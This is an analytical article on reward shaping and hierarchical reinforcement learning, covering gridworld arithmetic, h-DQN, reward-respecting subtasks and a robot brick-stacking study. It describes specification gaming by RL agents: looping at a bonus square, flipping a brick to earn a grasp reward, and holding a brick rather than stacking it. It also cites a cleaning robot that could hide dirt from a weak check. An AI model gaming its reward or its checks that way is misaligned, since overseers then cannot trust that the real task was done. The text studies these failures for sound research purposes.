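A smaller bonus would be safe. The two choices have equal value when 0.9b / 0.19 = 0.729, so the bonus b must be below about 0.154. But this limit depends on the distance to the exit. If the exit were ten steps beyond the key instead of four, any bonus above about 0.082 would keep the agent at the key. To set a safe bonus, the designer needs to know roughly how long the rest of the route is, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

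Now suppose the designer gives the key square a potential of 0.3 and every other square 0. Stepping off the key square gives a reward of −0.3. Stepping back on one step later gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which discounts to 0.243, and stepping off again a step after that gives −0.3, which discounts to −0.243. These later rewards cancel in pairs, so looping forever is worth −0.3. Leaving is worth 0.729 − 0.3 = 0.429. Shaping lowers both values by 0.3, so leaving is still better by 0.729, as it was without shaping.

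When the key is an option, the upper level can choose to send the agent there. If the upper level receives only the task reward, it gains nothing by looping. Sending the agent back to the key takes two steps and yields no reward, which lowers the discounted value of the exit from 0.729 to 0.81 × 0.729 = 0.590. The controller still receives its intrinsic reward for each visit, but the upper level chooses the next subgoal.

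### A lever missing from the list

We now add a lever near the start that opens a second route to the exit. This route takes three steps, including the pull, so an agent that uses it gets a return of 0.9² = 0.81. The route through the key takes six steps and gives a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

If the upper level can choose only the key and the door as subgoals, the agent can never do better than 0.590. The upper level can learn from the task reward to stop choosing a useless subgoal, but it can't add a missing one. A fixed list can therefore restrict the available policies even when it leaves the objective intact, and more training doesn't remove that restriction. A bonus can instead corrupt the objective, so that the agent prefers something other than the task.

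A bonus can also cause the second loss. Suppose the designer stops the farming by giving the 0.3 only for the first visit to the key. The route through the key is then worth 0.27 + 0.590 = 0.860 to the agent, more than the lever's 0.81, so the agent still finishes the task but takes the longer route, as it does with the restricted list. Any one-time bonus larger than about 0.244 has this effect.

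The table gives the task return of the policy that is best for the agent under each arrangement.

| What the designer sets up | What the agent does | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.3 for every visit to the key | Loops at the key | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.3 for the first visit only | Leaves through the door | 0.590 |
| Potential of 0.3 on the key square | Uses the lever | 0.81 |
| List of key and door | Leaves through the door | 0.590 |
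| List of key and door, plus basic actions | Uses the lever | 0.81 |
| List of key and door, with the upper level also earning 0.3 per visit to the key | Loops at the key | 0 |

Allowing basic actions removes the restriction, since the upper level can then walk to the lever one move at a time, but it also brings back some of the search that the subgoals were meant to avoid. An upper level that picks at random among four moves and two subgoals has a 1 in 36 chance of choosing the key and then the door, but only a 1 in 216 chance of choosing a particular sequence of three moves. The agent will probably learn the longer key-and-door route first, and will then need a reason to keep exploring. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical results showing that adding options to the basic actions does not necessarily make a problem easier to solve.

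Rewarding the upper level for reaching subgoals brings back the farming. If it earns 0.3 each time the agent reaches the key, it faces the same choice as the original agent, between looping, worth 1.42, and leaving, worth 0.729. The problem would be worse in h-DQN, where the upper level discounts once per pursuit. Looping would be worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3 and exiting would be worth 1, and any bonus above 0.1 would keep the agent at the key. A hierarchy prevents farming because its upper level is rewarded only for the task, so a designer who adds subgoal bonuses there to speed up learning removes that protection.

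### Subgoals that belong to the task

Requiring an agent to visit the flags in Ng and colleagues' grid would not rule out any valid solution, because an agent that reaches the goal without them hasn't done the task. The key in the lever room is only a hint, useful if the designer knows no better route, and an agent that leaves the room without it has still succeeded.

When the subgoals are part of the task, the designer can write them into the task reward. One way is to use a reward machine, a small diagram of states and arrows that runs alongside the environment. When the agent triggers a named event, such as picking up flag 2, the machine follows the matching arrow to its next state and gives the reward written on that arrow. For the flag grid, the machine needs one state for each number of completed subgoals, so its current state is the n in Φ₀. The agent observes its own position and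 the machine's state, which together are enough to determine what it should do next.

A reward machine defines the task, so in principle it has no separate true reward to distort. This makes it poorly suited to hints, because any hint becomes part of the task. If the designer of the lever room wrote a machine that rewarded only reaching the key, door and exit in that order, an agent that left by the lever would get no reward.

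Most subgoal lists contain both required subgoals and hints. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the key resembles a flag, because the doors stay locked without it. The ladders on the list are hints about the route, and a player who found a faster way could skip one without losing anything.

### Commanding or rewarding

Burden and Kudenko (2020), in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction between h-DQN and their own method. The upper level in h-DQN takes control of the agent, while the upper level in their method is a rough map of the environment that adds reward when the agent makes progress on it but never chooses an action.

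To build the map, they divide each dimension of the state into equal intervals. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, they use 50 intervals each for position and speed, which makes 2,500 cells. The agent first explores for 500 episodes without learning a policy, while the program records which cells it moves between. The program weights each move by the task reward lost along the way, which in Mountain Car is 1 per action. It then finds the lowest total weight of any path from each cell to the goal, and uses the negative of that total as the cell's potential. In two other small test problems, every move between cells has a weight of 1. On all three problems, DQN with a potential of this kind clearly outperformed ordinary DQN in the same running time, including the time spent exploring.

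The designer doesn't name any subgoals here, but still chooses the number of intervals and marks the goal cells. Burden and Kudenko expect the method to struggle when the state has many dimensions, because the number of cells grows too quickly. A screen of pixels would be far too large to divide this way.

They see advantages on both sides. An upper level that controls the agent can use its information immediately, by sending the agent somewhere. A potential can influence the agent only after the agent has made a useful move by itself. But a map used only to give rewards can be cruder. It can treat every recorded move as certain to succeed, since it rewards only moves that have already happened. An upper level that sets subgoals must account for whether the controller can reach them, which is where Le and colleagues thought h-DQN went wrong.

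Another reason a crude map does less damage as a potential is that the agent can still take a route the map omits and learn from the task reward that the route is better. An upper level that controlled the agent would never send it that way.

### Subgoals from people without expertise

Turning a list of subgoals into a useful potential is harder than the key example suggests. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people, half of them computer science students, to mark two subgoals in each of two navigation problems. In one, the agent moved through a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, and in the other it steered a ball around obstacles. For a third problem, in which a robot arm picks up a box and moves it to a target, they asked five people with no computing background to describe the behaviour in words, as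 if teaching a child. All five gave the same two subgoals: reach a position where the arm can grasp the box, then grasp it.

The obvious potential is a positive number on each subgoal and 0 everywhere else, as in the key example. In the four rooms, this potential made learning far slower. The agent needed an average of 376 episodes before it could reach the goal in under 50 steps, compared with 54 episodes without shaping. After 1,000 episodes it still averaged 552 steps, while the unshaped agent needed about 25.

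The theorem still holds for this potential, but Wiewiora's result suggests why it works so badly. The agent starts with a high estimate for the subgoal and an estimate of 0 for everything beyond it, including squares right next to the goal. In the key example, the agent loses 0.3 when it first steps towards the exit and regains most of that by stepping back. Until it finds the exit, it therefore has good reason to stay near the key. It will eventually learn to leave, but this may take a very long time.

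Okudo and Yamada's own potential is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in order, multiplied by a constant η, so it does not fall when the agent moves on. In the key example, with η at 0.3, the first step away from the key would bring a penalty of only 0.03, because the potential stays at 0.3 and the penalty comes only from discounting. They extend the proof to such history-dependent potentials. With people's subgoals, the agent in the four rooms got below 50 steps after 36 episodes instead of 54, but the difference was not statistically significant.

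Random subgoals did almost as well, at 38 episodes. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the grid's squares lie on a best route to the goal, so careful choice makes little difference. In the ball problem the share was about 20%, and random subgoals again came close to people's. For the robot arm, no random subgoal lay on a best route. The arm took an average of 75 rounds of training to reach a 60% success rate with people's subgoals, compared with 110 without shaping and 175 with random subgoals. The advantage of people's subgoals was significant at that level only over random subgoals and the obvious potential. The experiment had few runs, but it suggests that human knowledge is most valuable where useful subgoals are rare.

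People supplied the subgoals without any training, but the researchers still had to choose η. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 in the four rooms, where a poor choice, such as 1, could make learning worse. The best value in both navigation problems was a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. A designer who uses a potential therefore still has to set the size of the added reward, but a poor choice slows learning without changing which policy is best.

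### Letting the agent work out the potential

Goal-Space Planning, the method of Lo and colleagues, calculates the potential from the subgoals instead of asking a designer to choose it. The designer, or some other program, supplies the subgoals and the region around each one from which the agent may try to reach it. The agent then learns two numbers for each nearby state s and subgoal g: r(s, g), the discounted reward it can expect on the way, and Γ(s, g), the discounted probability of getting there. It uses these to estimate the value of every subgoal:

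v(g) = max over nearby g′ of [ r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) · v(g′) ]

With only a few subgoals, the agent can repeat this calculation many times using little computation. A reward found at the goal then spreads to distant subgoals after a single episode, whereas ordinary Q-learning would pass it back one state at a time. The agent uses the same formula to compute the value of any other state from the best subgoal near it.

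Lo and colleagues used the calculated values as a potential instead of having the agent head for whichever nearby subgoal looks best, because a policy that has to pass through the subgoals may miss the best route, as in the lever room. A version that learned directly from the subgoal values either learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy in every environment they tested. With the potential, agents in the four rooms and in two versions of the ball problem learned much faster than agents without it, and ended up with routes of about the same length.

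Poorly placed subgoals could still leave the agent on a worse route. In one experiment, the four rooms had two routes to the goal, one slightly longer, and the subgoals lay only along the longer one. The agent learned that route and kept taking it. The potential had not changed the optimal policy, but it had drawn the agent to the longer route early on, and the agent then explored too little to find the shorter one. The same could happen in the lever room, even with basic actions allowed.

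Lo and colleagues also put lava on the shorter route, with a penalty of 20 per square, to study how agents adapt. Agents with subgoals on the longer route switched fastest. Agents became more likely to take the longer route under every arrangement of subgoals, but the increase seemed smallest when there were no subgoals near the goal.

The size of the rewards mattered again with neural networks. When the researchers added the same potential to a version of DQN in the ball problem, the agent settled on a poor policy. Some of the shaping rewards were ten times as large as the task reward, which had not been a problem for the simpler learners. Multiplying the shaping rewards by 0.1 solved the problem, and so did limiting them to between −1 and 1. Multiplying keeps the guarantee, because a tenth of a potential is still a potential, but limiting generally breaks it, because the limited rewards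 no longer cancel along a path.

Some algorithms gain little from a potential. Lo and colleagues explain that methods such as PPO update the policy using the sum of all later rewards, where the potential's intermediate terms have already cancelled, so almost none of its guidance reaches the update. This cancellation is also what makes a potential safe. A designer who uses PPO therefore has more reason to add a plain bonus instead, despite its risks.

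Goal-Space Planning still needs someone to supply the subgoals, though the researchers expect a complete agent to discover them for itself. But its r(s, g) term includes any penalties the agent receives on the way to a subgoal, so a subgoal gets a lower value if the route to it is heavily penalized. The agent also learns to reach each subgoal while collecting as much reward as it can along the way, whereas h-DQN's controller receives the same reward of 1 for arriving, regardless of the penalties on its route.

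## A two-room gridworld where the route to the subgoal is costly

A well-chosen subgoal can still do harm if the reward for reaching it ignores the penalties along the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a two-room gridworld. The agent starts in one room and must pass through a single opening, the hallway, to reach the goal in the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A field of grey cells lies between the start and the hallway, and each step onto a grey cell gives a reward of -1. All other steps give 0, and γ is 0.99.

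The best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. The penalty of 1 comes before the reward of 1 and is discounted less, so a route that touches even one grey cell has a negative return and is worse than staying at the start forever.

### Two ways to define the subtask

Sutton and colleagues score any option, from a state s, as

v(s) = E[ c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ + γᵏ⁻¹ · z(sₖ) ]

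Here k is the number of steps before the option stops, c₁ to cₖ are the amounts it collects on the way, sₖ is the state where it stops, and z is the value of stopping there. Choosing c and z defines a subtask, and the option with the highest score solves it.

For the shortest-path subtask, c is −1 at every step. The stopping value is 0 at the hallway and minus infinity elsewhere, so the option can't improve its score by stopping early. The score depends only on the number of steps, and a step into a grey cell counts the same as any other. h-DQN's controller has much the same incentive, since it receives 1 on arrival and discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more.

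For a reward-respecting subtask, c is the task reward, so each grey cell the option crosses lowers its return. The stopping value is the estimated value of the state where the option stops, plus a bonus if that state is the designer's subgoal. In this experiment, stopping at the hallway was worth 1. The path around the field reaches the hallway in 12 steps, so its discounted return is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895.

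Suppose the direct path takes 8 steps, and the third, fourth and fifth land on grey cells. The paths' scores under the two subtasks are then as follows.

| Path to the hallway | Steps | Grey cells | Shortest-path score | Reward-respecting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the field | 8 | 3 | −7.7 | −2.0 |
| Around the field | 12 | 0 | −11.4 | 0.9 |

The shortest-path subtask ranks the two paths in the opposite order to the task reward, so it is a hackable proxy under Skalse and colleagues' definition. The subgoal is correct, and the only fault is that the subtask's reward leaves out the cost of the route.

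### The value of stopping

The bonus comes from a general formula. The agent describes each state by a list of numbers called features, x₁(s) to x_d(s), and estimates the state's value by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding up the results. For the subtask of reaching a state where feature i is high, the stopping value is

zᵢ(s) = [ w₁x₁(s) + … + w_d x_d(s) ] − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

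The sum in brackets is the agent's ordinary estimate of how much task reward it can still earn from s, so a state with the desired feature gets a lower value if the agent expects little further reward from it. The second term subtracts feature i's usual contribution, and the third adds a larger one using the bonus weight w̄ᵢ, one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time. Together, these two terms add a bonus of (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s), which is zero if the state lacks the feature.

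The gridworld has 72 features, one for each cell apart from the goal. Each is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore sets the hallway's stopping value to its bonus weight, which is 1, and every other cell's stopping value to that cell's ordinary estimated value.

The option stops where the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. In the second room, the learned option returns to the hallway from cells near it, but goes to the goal from cells closer to the goal.

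Without a bonus, the subtask would be roughly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing. With too large a bonus, the penalties along the way no longer matter. Sutton and colleagues tried bonus weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. With 100, the option went back to taking the shortest path through the field, and with 10 it behaved somewhere in between. This happens because the benefit of arriving sooner grows with the bonus. In the illustrative numbers above, the direct path arrives four steps sooner, which is worth only about 0.04 when the hallway is worth 1, but 3.7 when the hallway is worth 100, more than the 2.9 in discounted penalties. The designer still has to choose the size of a reward, as with a shaping bonus.

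An older maze shows why the stopping value should include the state's ordinary value. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Every move gives a reward of −1. The subtask "exit" includes this task reward but gives both doors a stopping value of 0, so the robot leaves by the nearer door. The goal is two moves from the upper exit and six from the lower one, so a robot that saves one move by using the lower door needs four extra moves afterward.

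Stopping values of −2 and −6 would solve the problem, but the programmer would have to guess them. The reward-respecting formula instead takes its stopping values from the agent's own estimates, but this works only once the agent has learned something about the main task. In the two-room experiment, those estimates were still zero when the agent learned its options. The bracketed sum therefore contributed nothing, and the option went around the field only because of the penalties on the way.

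The same work on MAXQ reports that completion tests are easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room, returns to the second, and repeats this forever. Counting only the goal as success removes the loop, but such mistakes are harder to spot in a more complex task.

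### Planning with each option

Sutton and colleagues wanted options mainly for planning, in which an agent improves its value estimates by calculation instead of by acting. Their agent first learned the option while moving at random. It then took 50,000 more random steps to learn a model of what each basic action and the option would do from any cell. Finally, it updated the values of randomly chosen cells with the rule

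V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) · V(s′) ]

Here o is a basic action or an option, r(s, o) is the expected discounted task reward it collects before stopping, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that it stops in s′, discounted for the time it takes. The sum runs over all states s′. One look-ahead is one calculation of the bracketed expression for a single cell and a single choice of o. The experiment measured how many look-aheads the agent needed to find the value of the start cell.

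Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with basic actions alone, but slower with the shortest-path option. Sutton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the slowdown. Adding an option means five look-aheads per cell instead of four, and the shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route. These reasons are compatible, since an option that seldom gives the highest value adds 25% to the work and contributes little. The reward-respecting option adds the same amount of work but still made planning faster.

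Even so, all three planners eventually found the optimal policy. The four basic actions were always available, so the agent could ignore an option that crossed the field. If the agent had no basic actions and its only choice at the start was the shortest-path option, it would have to cross the grey cells.

h-DQN's meta-controller is in a similar position, because its list contains only subgoals. It receives the task reward, so it could learn that sending the agent to the hallway is expensive, but it has no way to request a different route. This goes beyond the restriction from a subgoal missing from the list, since here the right subgoal is on the list and only the path is wrong. The designer could add another subgoal at the bottom of the first room, so that two short trips would lead around the field. That would require the designer to know where the field is.

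The result concerns which options are worth having once the agent knows its surroundings. It provides little evidence about how to find a rare reward, because a random walk easily covers 72 cells and the planner could update any cell, including those next to the goal.

### Four rooms with unreliable moves

The researchers repeated the comparison in a larger world with four rooms, four hallways and another grey region. A move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in each of the other three directions one-ninth of the time. They gave the planner one of four sets of options, or none:

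- reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, with a bonus weight of 1
- shortest-path options to the same hallways
- eigenoptions, which an algorithm derives from how the states connect, without using the task reward
- options from option-critic, a method that learns options directly from the task reward without any subgoals

Reward-respecting options again gave the fastest planning, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic. The shortest-path options probably did better than in the two-room world because most of them had no grey cells to avoid. The reward-respecting options mostly took the shortest path too, detouring only where the grey region was in the way.

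Planning with basic actions alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, but it ended slightly ahead of every other method. The difference in early speed is the more useful result. The final ranking means little because the score was the planner's own estimate of the start state's value, and with many of the methods this estimate rose slightly above the highest possible value.

Option-critic came last even though it learns only from the task reward and reliably reached the goal when it acted on its own. It learned only about the cells it usually visited on the way, so its options often looked random elsewhere. The planner considered these options from every cell, including those where the agent had never practised them and they could be useless.

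### The same problem in the key room

Nobody has run this comparison in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so this is an inference from how h-DQN works. Kulkarni and colleagues' controller earns its reward only if Joe survives until he touches the key, since hitting the skull ends the episode. Its reward does not depend on whether Joe can then leave alive. If one jump reached the key a step sooner but landed Joe in front of the skull, discounting would favour that jump. A robot can fail in a similar way if it is rewarded for a grasp that makes stacking impossible.

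The actual agent scored around 400, so it usually left the room alive. Perhaps the room has no shortcut of this kind, or the safe route to the key is also the quickest.

A reward-respecting subtask would not necessarily do better here. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, so the task reward up to the key is the same on a safe route as on a fatal one. Any difference between them would have to come from the stopping value. Once the agent has learned that opening a door gives 300 points, a state where Joe holds the key and is safe will have a higher estimate than one where he is about to die. Before the agent has opened a door, both estimates are about zero, so the subtask gives it no reason to prefer either state.

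One advantage of the learned estimate is that an agent with lives to spare could still learn to die on purpose after taking the key. A fixed, hand-written penalty for dying would discourage this.

### What the remedy needs

The remedy works only if the task reward differs between good and bad routes before the agent reaches the subgoal. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with options that an algorithm derives from a map of the environment. One version of the map reflects the number of steps between two states, and the other reflects the reward the agent collects between them. In four gridworlds, most steps gave a reward of −1, but steps onto red tiles gave −20, and the shortest route to the goal crossed some red tiles.

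Options from the second map were better at avoiding the red tiles. Detours take time, so the agent visited slightly fewer states, but it learned to earn a high return sooner. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar setup and also found that methods that account for reward were better at reaching the optimal return.

The advantage disappears when the rewards provide no information about the route. Tse and colleagues prove that if every state gives the same negative reward, the two maps have the same eigenvectors, which the algorithm uses to build its options. In experiments with uniform rewards, the two kinds of option behaved very similarly. The key room is close to this case because every step before the key gives a reward of 0.

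Machado also worked on Wayfarer, the agent that finds its own long actions. Lintunen and Machado write that when rewards are sparse, methods that base their options on reward "have no signal to build on". Wayfarer's options therefore don't use the task reward, and only the network that chooses among options and basic actions learns from it. In a run of Montezuma's Revenge, this network used options heavily soon after the agent reached a new room and seemed to move towards basic actions as the room became familiar. The agent in the two-room world had the same safeguard, because it could replace a costly option with basic actions.

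An option learned with the task reward included is also harder to reuse. The option that goes around the grey field would make a pointless detour if the field disappeared, and would have to be learned again if the field moved. The work on MAXQ accepts subtasks that are learned without regard to what comes next, partly because they are easier to share between tasks.

The remedy also leaves most of the subgoal list to the designer. Sutton and colleagues say that the features could come from a domain expert or from the hidden units of a neural network. In their experiments, they picked the hallways and gave the agent a separate feature for every cell, so the completion test took no work. They say the remaining problem is deciding which features to maximise, which is much the same as deciding what belongs on the list. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026)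 use an algorithm for part of this decision. It picks a few relevant features for each subgoal, and they report rapid exploration in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Sub-agents and oversight

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that hierarchy could help people supervise agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses tasks where checking the true objective takes too much effort to do often. For an office-cleaning robot, the best measure might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. An easier measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, would give the robot an incentive to hide the dirt.

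Amodei and colleagues suggest hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach. A top-level agent could learn from very sparse rewards, while its sub-agents would get frequent synthetic rewards for completing their assignments and could delegate parts of those assignments further. People would then need to evaluate only the top level's results, and only occasionally. Amodei and colleagues call this approach particularly promising in combination with neural networks, and cite h-DQN.

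The main difficulty, raised in a footnote, is that sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the goals of the people who built it. The shortest-path option is a small example. It reaches the hallway every time, so a supervisor who checked only for that would find nothing wrong.

One of the earliest designs of this type makes the mismatch deliberate. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), managers reward sub-managers for obeying "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". This keeps each level's job simple, because a sub-manager only has to learn to do what it is told, but it leaves only the manager with an incentive to correct a bad command.

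*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the rule. Its lower level maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the return from the task reward, Rᴵ is the return from following the upper level's directions, and α is a weight set by the designer. This would give the lower level an incentive to avoid the grey field, provided α was not too large. In the key room, it would learn only from the directions until it first reached the key.

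Passing the task reward down to sub-agents conflicts with the reason for using synthetic rewards. A reward-respecting subtask requires the penalty for each step, but the supervision proposal is meant for tasks where people can only rarely evaluate the real objective. Amodei and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that an agent could train a model on those few evaluations and use it to predict the reward everywhere else. Sub-agents could take their penalties from such a model, but they would avoid the grey field only if the model had learned that grey cells carry a penalty. It could learn this only from evaluations that took those cells into account.

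## Robot brick stacking with rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking

Stacking one brick on another suits stage-by-stage rewards because a robot has to reach the first brick, grasp it and place it on the second, in that order. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tried several sets of stage rewards for this task and reported how some of them went wrong. They simulated two Lego Duplo bricks and a Jaco arm, which has six joints and three fingers. The arm had 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds) to pick up one brick and stack it on the other.

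At every step, the agent chose a speed for each of the nine joints. The simulator supplied the bricks' positions and orientations, and their distances from the point where the fingertips meet, so the agent didn't have to find the bricks in a camera image. In versions without the distance from the fingertips to the brick, learning took two to three times as many steps. The learning algorithm was an extension of DDPG, a relative of DQN that can output continuous values such as joint speeds.

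### Five reward terms

The full reward had three fixed amounts for completing stages and two that varied with distance.

| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingertips' meeting point is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.0 |
| Distance to the brick | Rises as the gripper approaches the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
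| Distance to the stack | Rises as the held brick approaches its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The agent earns these amounts at every step, not just once per stage. Popov and colleagues count an agent as a robust stacker if its return exceeds 100, which is possible in 150 steps only if the agent keeps earning 1 per step while the bricks stay stacked. The amounts also seem to replace one another rather than add up, since the range for a held brick starts at 0.25, the reward for a grasp.

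The researchers trained ten agents with each of four combinations:

- With the stack reward alone, the agents made no progress.
- With the grasp and stack rewards, they learned to grasp, but very slowly.
- With the reach, grasp and stack rewards, they learned to grasp much sooner and then got no further.
- With all five terms, they learned the full task.

The last group needed fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 robots could collect in under ten hours. The trained stacking policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts.

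Rewarding each of the three stages was not enough, because after lifting the brick, the stalled agents still had to find the right position by chance before they could stack it. The researchers added both distance terms at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The second term presumably mattered more, because the stalled agents could already grasp. It also contains more designer knowledge than a completion test, since it specifies where the arm should carry the brick.

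### Three failures

Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures while designing these reward terms. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasp reward depended on the brick's height, which the program measured at the wrong point on the brick.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. Krakovna later corrected this in the comments, writing that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the bottom face above 3 cm. The arm had therefore exploited the reward for grasping, not the one for stacking.

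The fault was in the completion test. In describing the grasp reward, Popov and colleagues assume that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper, but whether this is true depends on which part of the brick the program measures. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller test for a finished stack would also check that the brick's top face is above its bottom face and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. They warn that designers can easily leave out one of these conditions.

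In another failure, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The completion test was correct here, since the arm was holding the brick, but the later stacking stage depended on how the arm held it. Every grasp that lifts the brick earns the same 0.25, and an agent that has never stacked a brick has no reason to prefer one grasp over another. A stopping value learned from the main task, as in Sutton and colleagues' reward-respecting subtasks, could distinguish between the grasps, but only after the arm had managed a few stacks.

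The remaining failure came from the reward rule. The arm held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have meant losing the grasp reward before gaining the stack reward.

Popov and colleagues don't calculate when holding is the better choice, but their reward values allow a rough estimate. Suppose T steps remain and the arm is holding the brick very close to its place. Holding it there earns up to 0.5 per step, or 0.5T in total. Letting go costs k steps of reward and then earns 1 per step if the stack succeeds, which happens with probability p. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing more, letting go is worth about p(T − k). It is better than holding only if

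p > 0.5 · T / (T − k)

With 100 steps left and 10 lost, p has to be above 0.56 for stacking to earn more than holding. If p is below one half, holding always earns more. The threshold is a little lower if the arm can stay beside the fallen brick and earn the 0.125 for reaching. In that case, it is about 0.43 when k is close to zero.

An agent that has just learned to grasp will probably fail most of its first attempts at stacking. It can improve only by letting go of the brick, but letting go lowers its reward until it has improved. Holding the brick is mostly a local optimum, because a perfect stacker earns T − k by letting go, which is more than the 0.5T from holding whenever more than 2k steps remain. In the earlier example with the key bonus, looping was the best policy even for an agent that knew the way out.

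The second distance term guides the arm in carrying the brick, but it also doubles the success rate p above which letting go is worthwhile. Without it, holding would earn only 0.25 per step, and the threshold for p would be about one quarter. A larger stack reward would lower the threshold, and rewarding each stage only once would remove the reason to keep holding the brick.

### Starting partway through the task

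Popov and colleagues also tried putting their knowledge of the task into the starting states instead of the reward. In the simpler version, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. Some agents then learned the full task from the grasp and stack rewards alone, and agents with all five terms learned faster and more reliably. One likely reason is that an arm starting with the brick in its gripper can practise placing it early, which raises p.

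With only the stack reward, the agents still learned nothing. This is a little surprising, because other agents had learned each half of the task when rewarded for completing it. Perhaps the grasps that agents found by chance were too different from the ones in the prepared starting states.

In the finer version, the researchers took a controller that could already do the task and ran it for a random number of steps, up to the number it usually needed to finish. The learning agent then took over. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, while test episodes lasted the full 150. All ten agents learned to stack robustly within 1 million steps with only the stacking reward. None of the three failures could earn this reward, because it was not given for lifting or holding a brick.

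The method needs a successful trajectory, or a person or controller that can produce most of one. Salimans and Chen took theirs from a recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. Popov and colleagues mention human demonstrators as another source, but their experiment used a controller they had trained beforehand. The 1 million steps don't include that training. If the controller learned from the five-term reward, which seems likely, then the hardest part of the exploration still depended on the shaping rewards.

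Even the simpler version requires the designer to know that the arm must hold the brick before it can stack it. The grasp reward encodes the same knowledge, but a badly designed grasp reward can train the arm to do the wrong thing, while a useless starting state wastes episodes.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a successful trajectory. Their system, OmniReset, generates four kinds of starting state:

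- the gripper is somewhere above the table and the object lies on it
- the gripper is next to the object
- the gripper holds the object firmly in the air
- the object is at or near its goal, with the gripper touching it

The user names the object to move, provides a way to sample goal positions and marks out the robot's work area. The program calculates 1,000 possible grasps. It finds states near the goal by placing the object at the goal and knocking it loose with small random forces. The agents tend to learn backwards, succeeding first from states near the goal, even though nobody orders the states.

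OmniReset learned six simulated tasks, including stacking one cube on another in a chosen orientation. When the starting conditions varied widely, it clearly outperformed three methods that learned from 100 successful demonstrations. It also seems to cope with awkward grasps. When screwing a leg into a table, the arm picks up the leg and presses it against the tabletop to get a better grip. Training on a narrower range of grasps made learning slower and less successful.

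The agent can also ignore starting states that it doesn't need. In the task of putting a drawer into a cabinet, many training episodes began with the arm gripping the drawer firmly, but the trained arm never takes a firm grip. It repeatedly flips the drawer over and then pushes it in. Flipping the brick was a failure in Popov and colleagues' experiment, but flipping the drawer is a valid solution here because the drawer ends up in the cabinet.

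OmniReset's designers had to know that firm grasps and near-goal positions are good places to start, which limits the method to tasks that amount to moving one rigid object. They also kept some shaping in the reward, with terms for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, though the weights are the same for every task. On real robots, camera-based versions of the policies inserted a peg in 85% of trials, screwed in the leg in 56% and inserted the drawer in 15%.

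### A separate policy for each reward

*Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018), which shares several authors with the 2017 study, keeps the intermediate rewards but stops them from competing with the main one. Its method, scheduled auxiliary control (SAC-X), trains a separate policy to collect each reward. A scheduler picks a policy, lets it control the arm for a fixed time and then picks again. In the simulated stacking task, each episode lasted 360 steps and the scheduler picked twice.

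All the policies learn from all the recorded experience, so if the arm is trying to move one brick and happens to knock it against another, the stacking policy can learn from that.

Like h-DQN's meta-controller, the scheduler is trained to maximise only the task reward. It is cruder, because its choices depend on the average results of recent ones and don't take into account where the bricks are. But its main purpose is to gather useful experience. The main task has its own policy, which controls the joints directly and doesn't need the other policies once trained. A missing subgoal can therefore slow learning, but unlike in h-DQN, it can't rule out the best behaviour.

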